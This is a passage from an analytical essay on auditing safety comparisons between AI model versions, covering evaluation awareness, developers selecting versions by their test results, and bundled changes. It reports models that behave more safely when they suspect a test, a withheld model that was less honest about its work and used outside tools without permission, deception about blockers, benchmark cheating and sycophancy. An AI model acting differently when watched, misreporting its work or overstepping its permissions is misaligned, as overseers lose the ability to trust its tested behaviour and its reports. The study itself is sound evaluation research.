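Every model faces the same scenarios, weighted the same way, so differences in the mix of tasks cannot explain the ranking. Gray Swan also keeps the scenarios private, so developers are less likely to have trained models on them. But the models may have run with different scaffolds, reasoning effort or token budgets, and the tracker's front page does not list those settings. An auditor would want them for each model, along with the names of the models Gray Swan's researchers tried while writing the scenarios, since a scenario refined against one model may be harder for related models.

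Such differences are probably too small to explain the 62-point gap between the top and bottom of the ranking. The largest average scaffold effect on any benchmark in Gringras's experiment was about 19 points, but he did not measure cheating, so this is only a rough guide. The order near the top is much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% are just outside that interval, and their own rates are uncertain too. A modest difference in settings could change the order of these three.

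Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but sells private evaluations to AI developers. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads.

Cheating rates vary widely even within one company. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These models probably share an API and similar message formats, so the technical obstacles Anthropic and OpenAI faced are unlikely to explain the 55-point spread.

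## Training stages that change whether a model notices the test

An evaluator can give every model the same scenarios, as Gray Swan did, and some models may still recognize that they are being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and a model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Training can change how often a model notices a test, so awareness is a post-treatment variable when the treatment is a new version of the model. That complicates adjusting for awareness as an evaluator might for any other difference between two sets of runs.

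### Awareness across the training of OLMo 3

OLMo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which released copies saved at many points in training. According to the model cards, OLMo 3.1 differs from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Aranguri and Bloom found that OLMo 3.1 mentioned being tested nearly twice as often. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, then used the saved copies to find where in training these mentions arise.

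They ran 444 harmful or adversarial prompts eight times each on each copy. The prompts came from the benchmarks Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA (100 each) and AgentHarm (44). They then used a language model to check whether the written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test. Such mentions are called verbalised awareness.

| Training stage | What the model learns from | Change in verbalised awareness |
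|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A large body of text | Still only about 1.2% at the end |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Large rise, then a mild decline |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | Sharp fall |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that can be checked | Rise by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 2 to 2.5 on Fortress |

Fortress had the lowest rates of responses mentioning a test, probably because its prompts are more realistic and give more context. Short, blunt requests for harmful content led to far more mentions. During reinforcement learning, the rates on the five benchmarks tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that training changed a general tendency to mention tests.

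Awareness first rose because the model learned to imitate its fine-tuning data, in which 21% of the example answers to 6,735 safety prompts mentioned a test. In the preference data for the same prompts, 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones mentioned a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that awareness fell during preference training because 8% is less than 21%. A reader objected that preference optimisation learns from the contrast within each pair, which here should have encouraged mentions of a test. This is a good objection, and the fall has no settled explanation.

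Another reader found a note in the project's files saying that different judges had scored different stages. If so, a difference between stages could have come from the judge rather than the model. According to the reply, the note was out of date, and gpt-5-mini had scored every stage in the published results. The pretraining figure is still less comparable than the others, because the pretrained model had to be tested with a prompt format from the later stages.

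*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured the same stages with different prompts. It used 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with three answers to each, and the same judge assessed every answer. The table gives the share of answers with any sign of awareness, though most of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

| OLMo 3 | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-optimised | Final reasoning model |
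|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

In both studies, the 32B model's recognition of the test rose with fine-tuning and again with reinforcement learning. It fell with preference optimisation only in Bharadwaj and Kirk's data, so that fall may depend on the prompts.

Other models show similar changes. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Instruction tuning improved this ability more than a tenfold increase in size typically did. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes verbalised test awareness rising during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

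### Confounders and mediators

A mediator, unlike a confounder, lies on the path from the model version to the outcome. If a new version notices more tests, and noticing a test makes it behave more safely, awareness is a mediator. Adjusting for awareness would hide part of the version's effect, as adjusting for reasoning length would.

Let W(t) be 1 if version t would notice the test in a given run and 0 if not, and let Y(t, w) be the outcome for version t with awareness w. As before, t is 0 for the old version, A, and 1 for the new one, B. The total effect of the new version is E[Y(1, W(1))] − E[Y(0, W(0))], and it splits into two parts:

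Direct effect = E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0, W(0))]

Indirect effect = E[Y(1, W(1))] − E[Y(1, W(0))]

The direct effect is how B's behaviour would differ from A's if B noticed tests exactly when A did. The indirect effect is how much B's behaviour changes because it notices different tests than A does. Both contain Y(1, W(0)), the behaviour of B with A's awareness, which we cannot observe in an ordinary run.

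In an invented example, model A notices the test in 10% of runs and model B in 30%. Both are safe in 60% of the runs where they don't notice the test and 90% of the runs where they do, because noticing it makes them behave more safely. A's measured safety is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 63%, and B's is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69%. The total effect is 6 points, all of it indirect, through noticing the test.

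The 6 points are a real change in measured safety, so an audit of the test conditions should not adjust them away. But they poorly predict behaviour in use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. A developer who wants to predict that behaviour needs an estimate closer to the direct effect.

### Dropping the aware runs

In the example, discarding every run in which the model mentioned a test gives the correct direct effect, since it leaves both versions at 60%. This works only because the aware runs did not differ from the rest in any other way.

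Suppose instead that awareness does not affect behaviour. On one prompt, both versions spot that the request is dangerous in half their runs. They refuse 90% of the time when they spot the danger and 50% when they don't, so each refuses in 70% of runs. A mentions a test in a random 10% of its runs, while B mentions one only after spotting the danger, in 60% of the runs where it does.

| Refusal rate | Version A | Version B | Apparent effect |
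|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Runs without a mention of a test | 70% | 61% | −9 points |
| Runs with a mention of a test | 70% | 90% | +20 points |

Dropping the aware runs makes B look worse than A, and matching aware runs with aware runs makes B look much better, although the two versions behave identically. This is collider bias again. The version and whether the model spots the danger both influence awareness, so selecting on awareness creates a link between them. Every run in the example used the same prompt, so matching on prompts would not help.

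Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 Fortress prompts that drew the most mentions of a test. The model refused in 44.7% of all runs but in only 34.7% of runs that didn't mention a test. An evaluator who dropped the runs that did would report a refusal rate ten percentage points lower.

That ten-point drop doesn't measure the effect of awareness, because prompts that make a model suspect a test also tend to make it refuse. When the model thought the user was testing its safety, its refusal rate was 45 points higher than in unaware runs. The difference shrinks to 35 points if every prompt counts equally. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared aware and unaware runs of the same Fortress question and found a modest difference in refusals that grew, unevenly, during reinforcement learning. This comparison removes differences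 between prompts, but not between runs of the same prompt, like those in the table.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by changing the model's awareness of the test themselves. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff did this by editing the written reasoning of eight open models on four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. In one experiment, they inserted a sentence about being tested and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a reflection on another subject. In a second experiment, they cut the reasoning just before it first mentioned a test and resampled until the model finished without mentioning one. As a control, they cut the reasoning just after the mention.

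The effects were small. Inserting the sentence a third of the way through the reasoning changed almost nothing, and removing mentions changed little. Inserting it at the very start had a larger effect, moving answers on the political benchmark 11.3 points towards taking no side. Models may settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, in which case the mention would result from the decision rather than cause it. The safety result is limited because these models seldom behaved unsafely on the benchmarks to begin with, which left little room for awareness to make them safer.

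Zhuang and Aranguri found much larger differences when they grouped responses by what the model thought the test was for. The model complied with 57.3% of harmful requests when it thought the user was testing its capabilities, such as following instructions, and 25.2% when it thought the user was testing its safety, meaning whether it would refuse. This is a gap of 32 points. They also steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The gap was 24 points when they steered away from awareness of being tested and 46 when they steered towards it.

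These gaps compare only aware runs, and steering changes which runs are aware. Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge that they can't tell whether steering altered the model's view of the test within a run or changed which runs were left to compare. Their insertion experiment provides better evidence. For each of 52 prompts, they took a run with no mention of a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning and sampled 50 continuations. Of 11 replacement sentences, 10 moved compliance in the predicted direction. The paper describes that direction inconsistently, but in its discussion, capability sentences lead to fewer refusals than safety sentences. The main contrast was 21.9 points, between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about testing "my ability to refuse". They concede that the second sentence obviously nudges the model to refuse, so some of the difference may come from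 the suggestion rather than from awareness.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Qwen3-32B also accounted for most of the safety effect that Knecht and colleagues found, while the other seven models showed little change. An average over all mentions of a test can hide opposite effects of the two kinds of mention.

Work on developers' own models suggests that awareness plays a larger role. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and injecting it reduced that behaviour. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as reporting that suppressing an internal pattern linked to awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", while random patterns had much smaller effects.

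Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, point out that a model may comply more readily if it thinks nothing real is at stake. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers would review its answer made it about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same message made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. An evaluator therefore can't assume that awareness makes every version look safer.

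### Awareness that a model does not mention

In the prompts behind that last comparison, neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. Experiments that edit written reasoning can't establish what unverbalised awareness does, and counts of mentions can be very misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, but when the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Adjusting for mentions would treat the newer model as less aware than the older one.

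Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to detect test awareness from a model's activations. One copy of Claude learns to describe an activation in words, and a second learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions showed signs of awareness in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified problems and under 1% in real conversations. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

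Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning can also leave its behaviour intact. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to Python code more often in tests. Resampling the reasoning removed every detected mention of a test, but the models still used type hints more in tests, by 7.0 points in one model and 65.3 in another. Because the researchers had trained the models to do this, the result shows that the behaviour can persist without the mentions, but not how common this is.

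Nobody yet has a dependable measure to replace mentions of the test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading activations, and none reliably predicted the sign. Heidari and colleagues could separate test prompts from real ones using activations in all six of their models, but this internal signal hardly correlated with what the models wrote. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to awareness across their open models, and only 1 of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Two evaluators who both "adjusted for awareness" could therefore be adjusting for nearly unrelated things.

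### What an audit can balance

An audit can balance prompt features that might reveal the test, provided they were fixed before the run. One such feature is realism, as rated by a single reference model that reads every prompt under the same instructions. This rating is a baseline covariate. It would not be one if each model version rated its own prompts, or if the reference model read the finished transcripts, because the version would then affect the rating.

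Realism becomes a confounder when evaluators make their tests more realistic between versions. Suppose half of A's runs and 80% of B's used realistic prompts. Suppose also that A is safe in 75% of runs on artificial prompts and 60% on realistic ones. The prognostic gap is 0.3 × (60 − 75) = −4.5 points, so the raw comparison makes B look 4.5 points less safe than it should.

An audit could rate the task and the scenario separately, since a single rating may be too crude. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the task a model receives from its environment, such as the user's messages and the tools' responses.

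Souly and colleagues compared their environment with real usage. They collected sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute had used Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each session, and they reran the tasks in a simulation where another model played the user and produced the tools' output. They then showed Claude models a real and a simulated transcript side by side and asked which was the test. Most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

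The simulation was therefore convincing for ordinary tasks. But models could still easily distinguish real use from the institute's actual safety tests, which gave them a chance to sabotage AI research. They often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject. Better simulation can't fully solve this, because some behaviour that worries evaluators would occur only in situations that are rare in real use.

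Matching prompts doesn't equalise test awareness between two versions. On the same sets of sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Any rating of the prompts' realism would be identical for the two models, so the audit would correctly find no imbalance. The difference in awareness is part of the version's effect, like everything else that training changed. An evaluator can report it as a second outcome alongside measured safety and keep all the runs in the main comparison.

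Model versions given identical scenarios can still face different tests. In the institute's setup, the model playing the user could return to an earlier point and try another approach, and often did so after the tested model refused or mentioned a test. The last attempt in each run is therefore partly selected for low awareness, and versions that voice more suspicion are restarted more often. Souly and colleagues report results for the last attempt, for any attempt and for the average over attempts. Scripting the user's messages would remove this selection, but a script can't respond to what the model does and may look more like a test.

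## A developer that chooses versions by their test results

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer chose which version the public would get by looking at the outcome, so outsiders who compare released versions are comparing versions that passed.

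### What OpenAI disclosed

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without human help but had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called OpenAI's decision a delay, while Zeff and Ray described it as a cancellation.

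These statements give the direction of two changes. To audit them, an outsider would also need the size of each change, the pass mark and the test conditions.

Much more has been published about GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that passed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception", and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists the card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was released in early September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles the dishonesty that Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra. Because these findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, they don't show whether, or by how much, it improved on the withheld model.

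OpenAI describes the website that holds these cards as a place for evaluations of deployed systems. Another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, has its own card there, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes a test of deceptive interactions with users. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra show roughly steady alignment, but alignment got worse in a version between them that was withheld. That version may be the most useful for studying whether training a model to work longer on its own makes it less honest.

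### The best of ten

Choosing by test results also inflates the score of the version chosen. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates that are each safe in 80% of runs. It tests each on 400 runs, which gives each score a standard error of 2 percentage points. Some candidates will score above 80% by chance, and the developer releases the one with the highest score.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected highest score among k candidates is

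E[highest score] = true rate + c(k) × standard error

where c(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates c is 1.54, so the winner's score will exceed the truth by 1.54 × 2 = 3.1 points on average. With two candidates the excess is 1.1 points, and with a hundred it is 5.0.

Suppose the old version is also safe in 80% of runs and takes the same test. A single new candidate would appear significantly safer than the old version about 2.5% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, while the highest-scoring of ten candidates would do so about 14% of the time.

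The audit cannot detect this error, because every candidate was run on the same prompts under the same settings and the prognostic gap is zero. The bias arises after the runs, when the developer uses their outcomes to decide which results to publish. A similar problem came from dropping runs in which a model noticed the test, but here the developer drops whole versions. Setting a pass mark has the same effect as picking the highest-scoring version. If a developer publishes only versions that score at least 82%, about 16% of versions with a true rate of 80% will pass, and their published scores will average 83%.

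Real candidates differ in safety, so the winner's lead is usually due partly to chance and partly to being safer. In the table, the true rates of ten candidates follow a normal distribution, and each measured rate again has a standard error of 2 points.

| Standard deviation of true rates | Winner's expected lead over the average candidate | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
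| 2 points | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 points | 6.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

Choosing versions by their test results is therefore a sensible way to find a safer one, and it works better when the candidates differ more. But it is a mistake to treat the chosen version's score as an estimate of how safe that version is.

A developer can also select among test conditions. Fortune (2026) found a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that its evaluation scores were "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model reasons. If five effort settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best of the five would be 2.3 points too high on average. A maximum is a reasonable measure of what a model can do at its best, but in a comparison the older version should have the same number of attempts. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers,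 told Fortune that GPT-6 Astra's system card did not always explain properly how OpenAI had run the evaluations.

### What a fresh test can remove

The simplest correction is to test the winner again on new items and report only the second result. The luck that made it win doesn't carry over to the new test, so in the first example its expected score falls back to 80%. Rerunning the old items would remove the luck in the model's random choice of words, but a candidate that happened to suit those items would suit them again.

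New items do not help if the developer has tuned the version to the test. Suppose a candidate fails on a set of prompts, and the developer trains it on similar prompts until its safe rate on them rises from 80% to 90%, while its safe rate in ordinary use rises only from 80% to 81%. A thousand new prompts from the same source will again give about 90%, because the improvement on that kind of prompt is real. However many such prompts are added, they will not show that the improvement hardly extends to anything else. An evaluator would need prompts from a source that was not used to train or choose the version.

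Developers often have good reasons to act on safety test results, because the tests are meant to help them fix faults. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and, according to Mowshowitz, adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. But once a developer has used a test to guide a repair, a better score on that test is weaker evidence of safety than the same score on a test that played no part in the repair.

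### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes, has had both problems. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants there and publish only the result they wanted. Meta tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4.

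If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would exceed its true value by 2.0 standard errors on average. To show that luck could matter in practice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, and the scores differed by 17 points. On the Arena's scale, that gap would predict that the higher-scoring copy wins about 52% of votes against the other.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In its experiment, a small model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts. The model won 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of its training mixture. Votes on new prompts would not remove the advantage gained from tuning on Arena data, because new prompts from the same users resemble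 the ones in the training data.

The Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the version a company releases, so that companies cannot report their best private result. They also objected that the paper's simulation of private testing treated the variants as equally good, and pointed out that the basketball player with the best shooting record is usually an unusually good shooter. The table above supports this objection, since much of the winner's lead is real when the candidates differ in quality. Luck will also affect the published score less if that score relies on votes cast after the company has made its choice.

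The reply doesn't address tuning, however, and the rule about released versions failed for Llama 4 itself. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version adapted for conversation, which differed from the model people could download. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their policies.

### Several changes under one version name

When a new version differs from the old one, people want to know why. Developers usually change the training data, the training method and the safeguards together, so comparing two versions measures only the combined effect of these changes. An invented example shows how misleading it can be to credit just one of them.

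| Share of safe runs | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old training data | 80% | 86% |
| New training data | 76% | 84% |

The new data lowered safety by 4 points under the old safeguards and 2 under the new ones. But the public sees the old version at 80% and the new one at 84%, and may conclude that training has made the model safer. A business that used the new model with the old safeguards would get 76%. To find this out, someone would have to build and test the two combinations the developer never released.

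"The effect of the version" is well defined if it means the effect of replacing one fixed system with another under stated conditions, but not if it means the effect of "more reasoning" or "better alignment training", which a developer can provide in many ways. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, made the same point about body weight. People can lose weight through exercise, diet or smoking, which affect health differently, so the effect of weight loss on mortality depends on the method.

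*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the effects of one kind of training can vary. The study tested twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose training history is public. OLMo 3 has two branches that start from the same base model. The "Instruct" branch was trained to answer directly, and the "Think" branch was trained to reason first. Another language model judged one response to each harmful request, and the table gives the share of final answers it considered unsafe.

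| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The final Think model gave unsafe answers more often than the final Instruct model on both benchmarks, by about 4 and 6 points, which is more than chance would explain. Latif and colleagues do not attribute the difference to training in reasoning, because the two branches also differ in their training data and objectives.

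Five other checkpoints support their caution. The Allen Institute trained these "RL-Zero" models with different objectives, and their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for instruction following to 55.7% for general tasks. Reinforcement learning had no single effect on safety here, even among models of the same family and size.

Latif and colleagues could isolate the effect of reasoning in a different model family, Qwen3, because users can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the model. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, though the increase for the largest model could be due to chance. This comparison shows the effect of a setting on a finished model. Measuring the effect of training a model to reason would require two training runs that differed only in whether they included that training.

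### Too few decisions to model

Analysts in the German breast-screening study could estimate how likely radiologists were to use the AI because they had data on hundreds of thousands of decisions. A developer's decision to release a version is a single event. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra, and every recorded difference between the two, including the deception score and the month, perfectly predicts which one was released, so two cases are not enough to estimate statistically which differences mattered.

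Pooling release decisions across developers and years would give a larger sample, but developers have different standards and change them. The sample would also lack most of the rejected versions, since developers rarely announce them. And if a developer always releases a version that meets its pass mark and never releases one that doesn't, its released and rejected versions have no overlap in test results.

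This limits what outsiders can infer about how developers choose versions, but the propensity score in the audit of two versions is still usable. That score describes how evaluators distributed runs between existing versions, and a log may hold thousands of such runs. An evaluator can use it to correct for different prompts or token budgets in the tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but not to estimate how withheld versions would have done.

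### When the whole version is enough

A buyer may reasonably reply that none of this matters much. A hospital choosing between two versions of an assistant will install one whole version. It needs to know which is safer in its own setting and has no use for an estimate of what the training data contributed. A regulator deciding whether a product may stay on sale is in a similar position. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands if trials show that they work.

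The argument is sound for decisions about one fixed version. It also supports concentrating audits on whole versions, where two systems can be given the same prompts. But the buyer needs an estimate for the system they will receive, including its safeguards, which the provider may change without changing the model's name. The developer's selection of versions matters to the buyer too, because a version that scored well partly by luck will tend to do worse in use.

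The effect of a whole version is less helpful for predicting how the next version will do. In the invented example, a regulator who saw safety rise from 80% to 84% might expect the developer's methods to keep working, even though the training had done harm that the safeguards hid. The developer needs to know the separate effects of training and safeguards even more, because it has to decide what to change.

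### Plans, disclosure and outside testers

A developer can limit selection by writing down the final test, its settings and the pass mark before training ends, and by keeping the test items away from the people who train the model. If a version fails and the developer tests a repaired version on the same items, those items have become part of development. A developer that expects several attempts should therefore prepare a separate set of items for each one.

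If developers disclosed the versions they withheld, outsiders could better judge how much of a published score is due to luck. A developer would have to describe only the checkpoints it ran the final test on, not every one saved in training. With the scores of all ten candidates, a reader could compare their spread with the standard error. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, as chance alone would produce, the winner's lead is probably mostly luck. A much wider spread would suggest real differences between the candidates. Disclosure puts a company at a disadvantage, because reporting a failed model invites bad headlines that other companies avoid by saying nothing. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

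Outside testers can choose their own evidence. Gray Swan's cheating test uses private scenarios, so a developer could not easily have used it to choose a version.

### Randomised release

A developer could also release a new version to a random half of its users and leave the others on the old one for a few weeks. Every user's propensity score would be 0.5, so neither users' tastes nor their tasks would confound the comparison. The results would come from new data, so luck in the tests used to choose the version would not inflate them. They would also come from real use, where tuning to a laboratory test gives no advantage. With more groups, the developer could randomise the safeguards separately from the model and so distinguish some of the effects that are bundled together in a version.

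Random assignment is suitable only for versions that have already passed basic safety tests, and it is poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations with the old version and 2 of every 100,000 with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need about 2.4 million conversations in each group and a reliable way to recognise the failure in all of them. Conversations from the same user are not independent, so the number needed would be higher.

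Even a perfect experiment measures only the outcomes its designers chose. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because it was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users react to different versions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update.

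A larger experiment would have estimated more precisely how much users liked the model. Flattery can raise approval and lower safety, so even an unbiased estimate could show approval rising while the model became less safe. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training. Approval was therefore both a training target and a measure of success, so a rise in approval was not independent evidence that the model had improved.

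The update was also a bundle of changes, including better use of feedback and of the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. If so, testing each change separately would have missed the problem, and only a test of the whole version that measured sycophancy could have found it before release.

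### A European rule that compares versions

Comparisons between versions already have a role in regulation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks those with the most capable models to have independent outsiders evaluate them, but makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. For each risk, the developer must meet three main conditions:

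- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- It knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

This is sensible for small updates, where a full evaluation would mostly repeat the last one. It also doesn't rely on a benchmark score alone, which would not be enough to settle the matter. But the second condition depends on a fair comparison. These benchmarks mostly measure dangerous abilities, so a low score counts in the model's favour. If the developer gives the new version a smaller token budget or a worse scaffold than the reference had, the new version will look less dangerous than it is. The audit of test conditions applies here, with the reference model as version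 A. The developer can usually avoid the problem by running both models again under the same settings.

Chance error can also let a more dangerous model qualify for the exception. Suppose the new model's true score is 3 points higher and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. A conventional test would find no significant difference about four times in five. If the developer treated that as proof that the models were similar, a noisier benchmark would make the exception easier to get. The Swedish breast-screening trial avoided this problem by setting in advance how much worse the new method could be and requiring the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit. A developer could do the same for each benchmark.

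This rule makes selection harder to deal with. A developer with ten candidates could submit the one with the lowest dangerous-capability score, and part of that low score would be luck. If the model qualifies for the exception, the developer no longer needs the outside evaluators whose fresh tests could have corrected the error.
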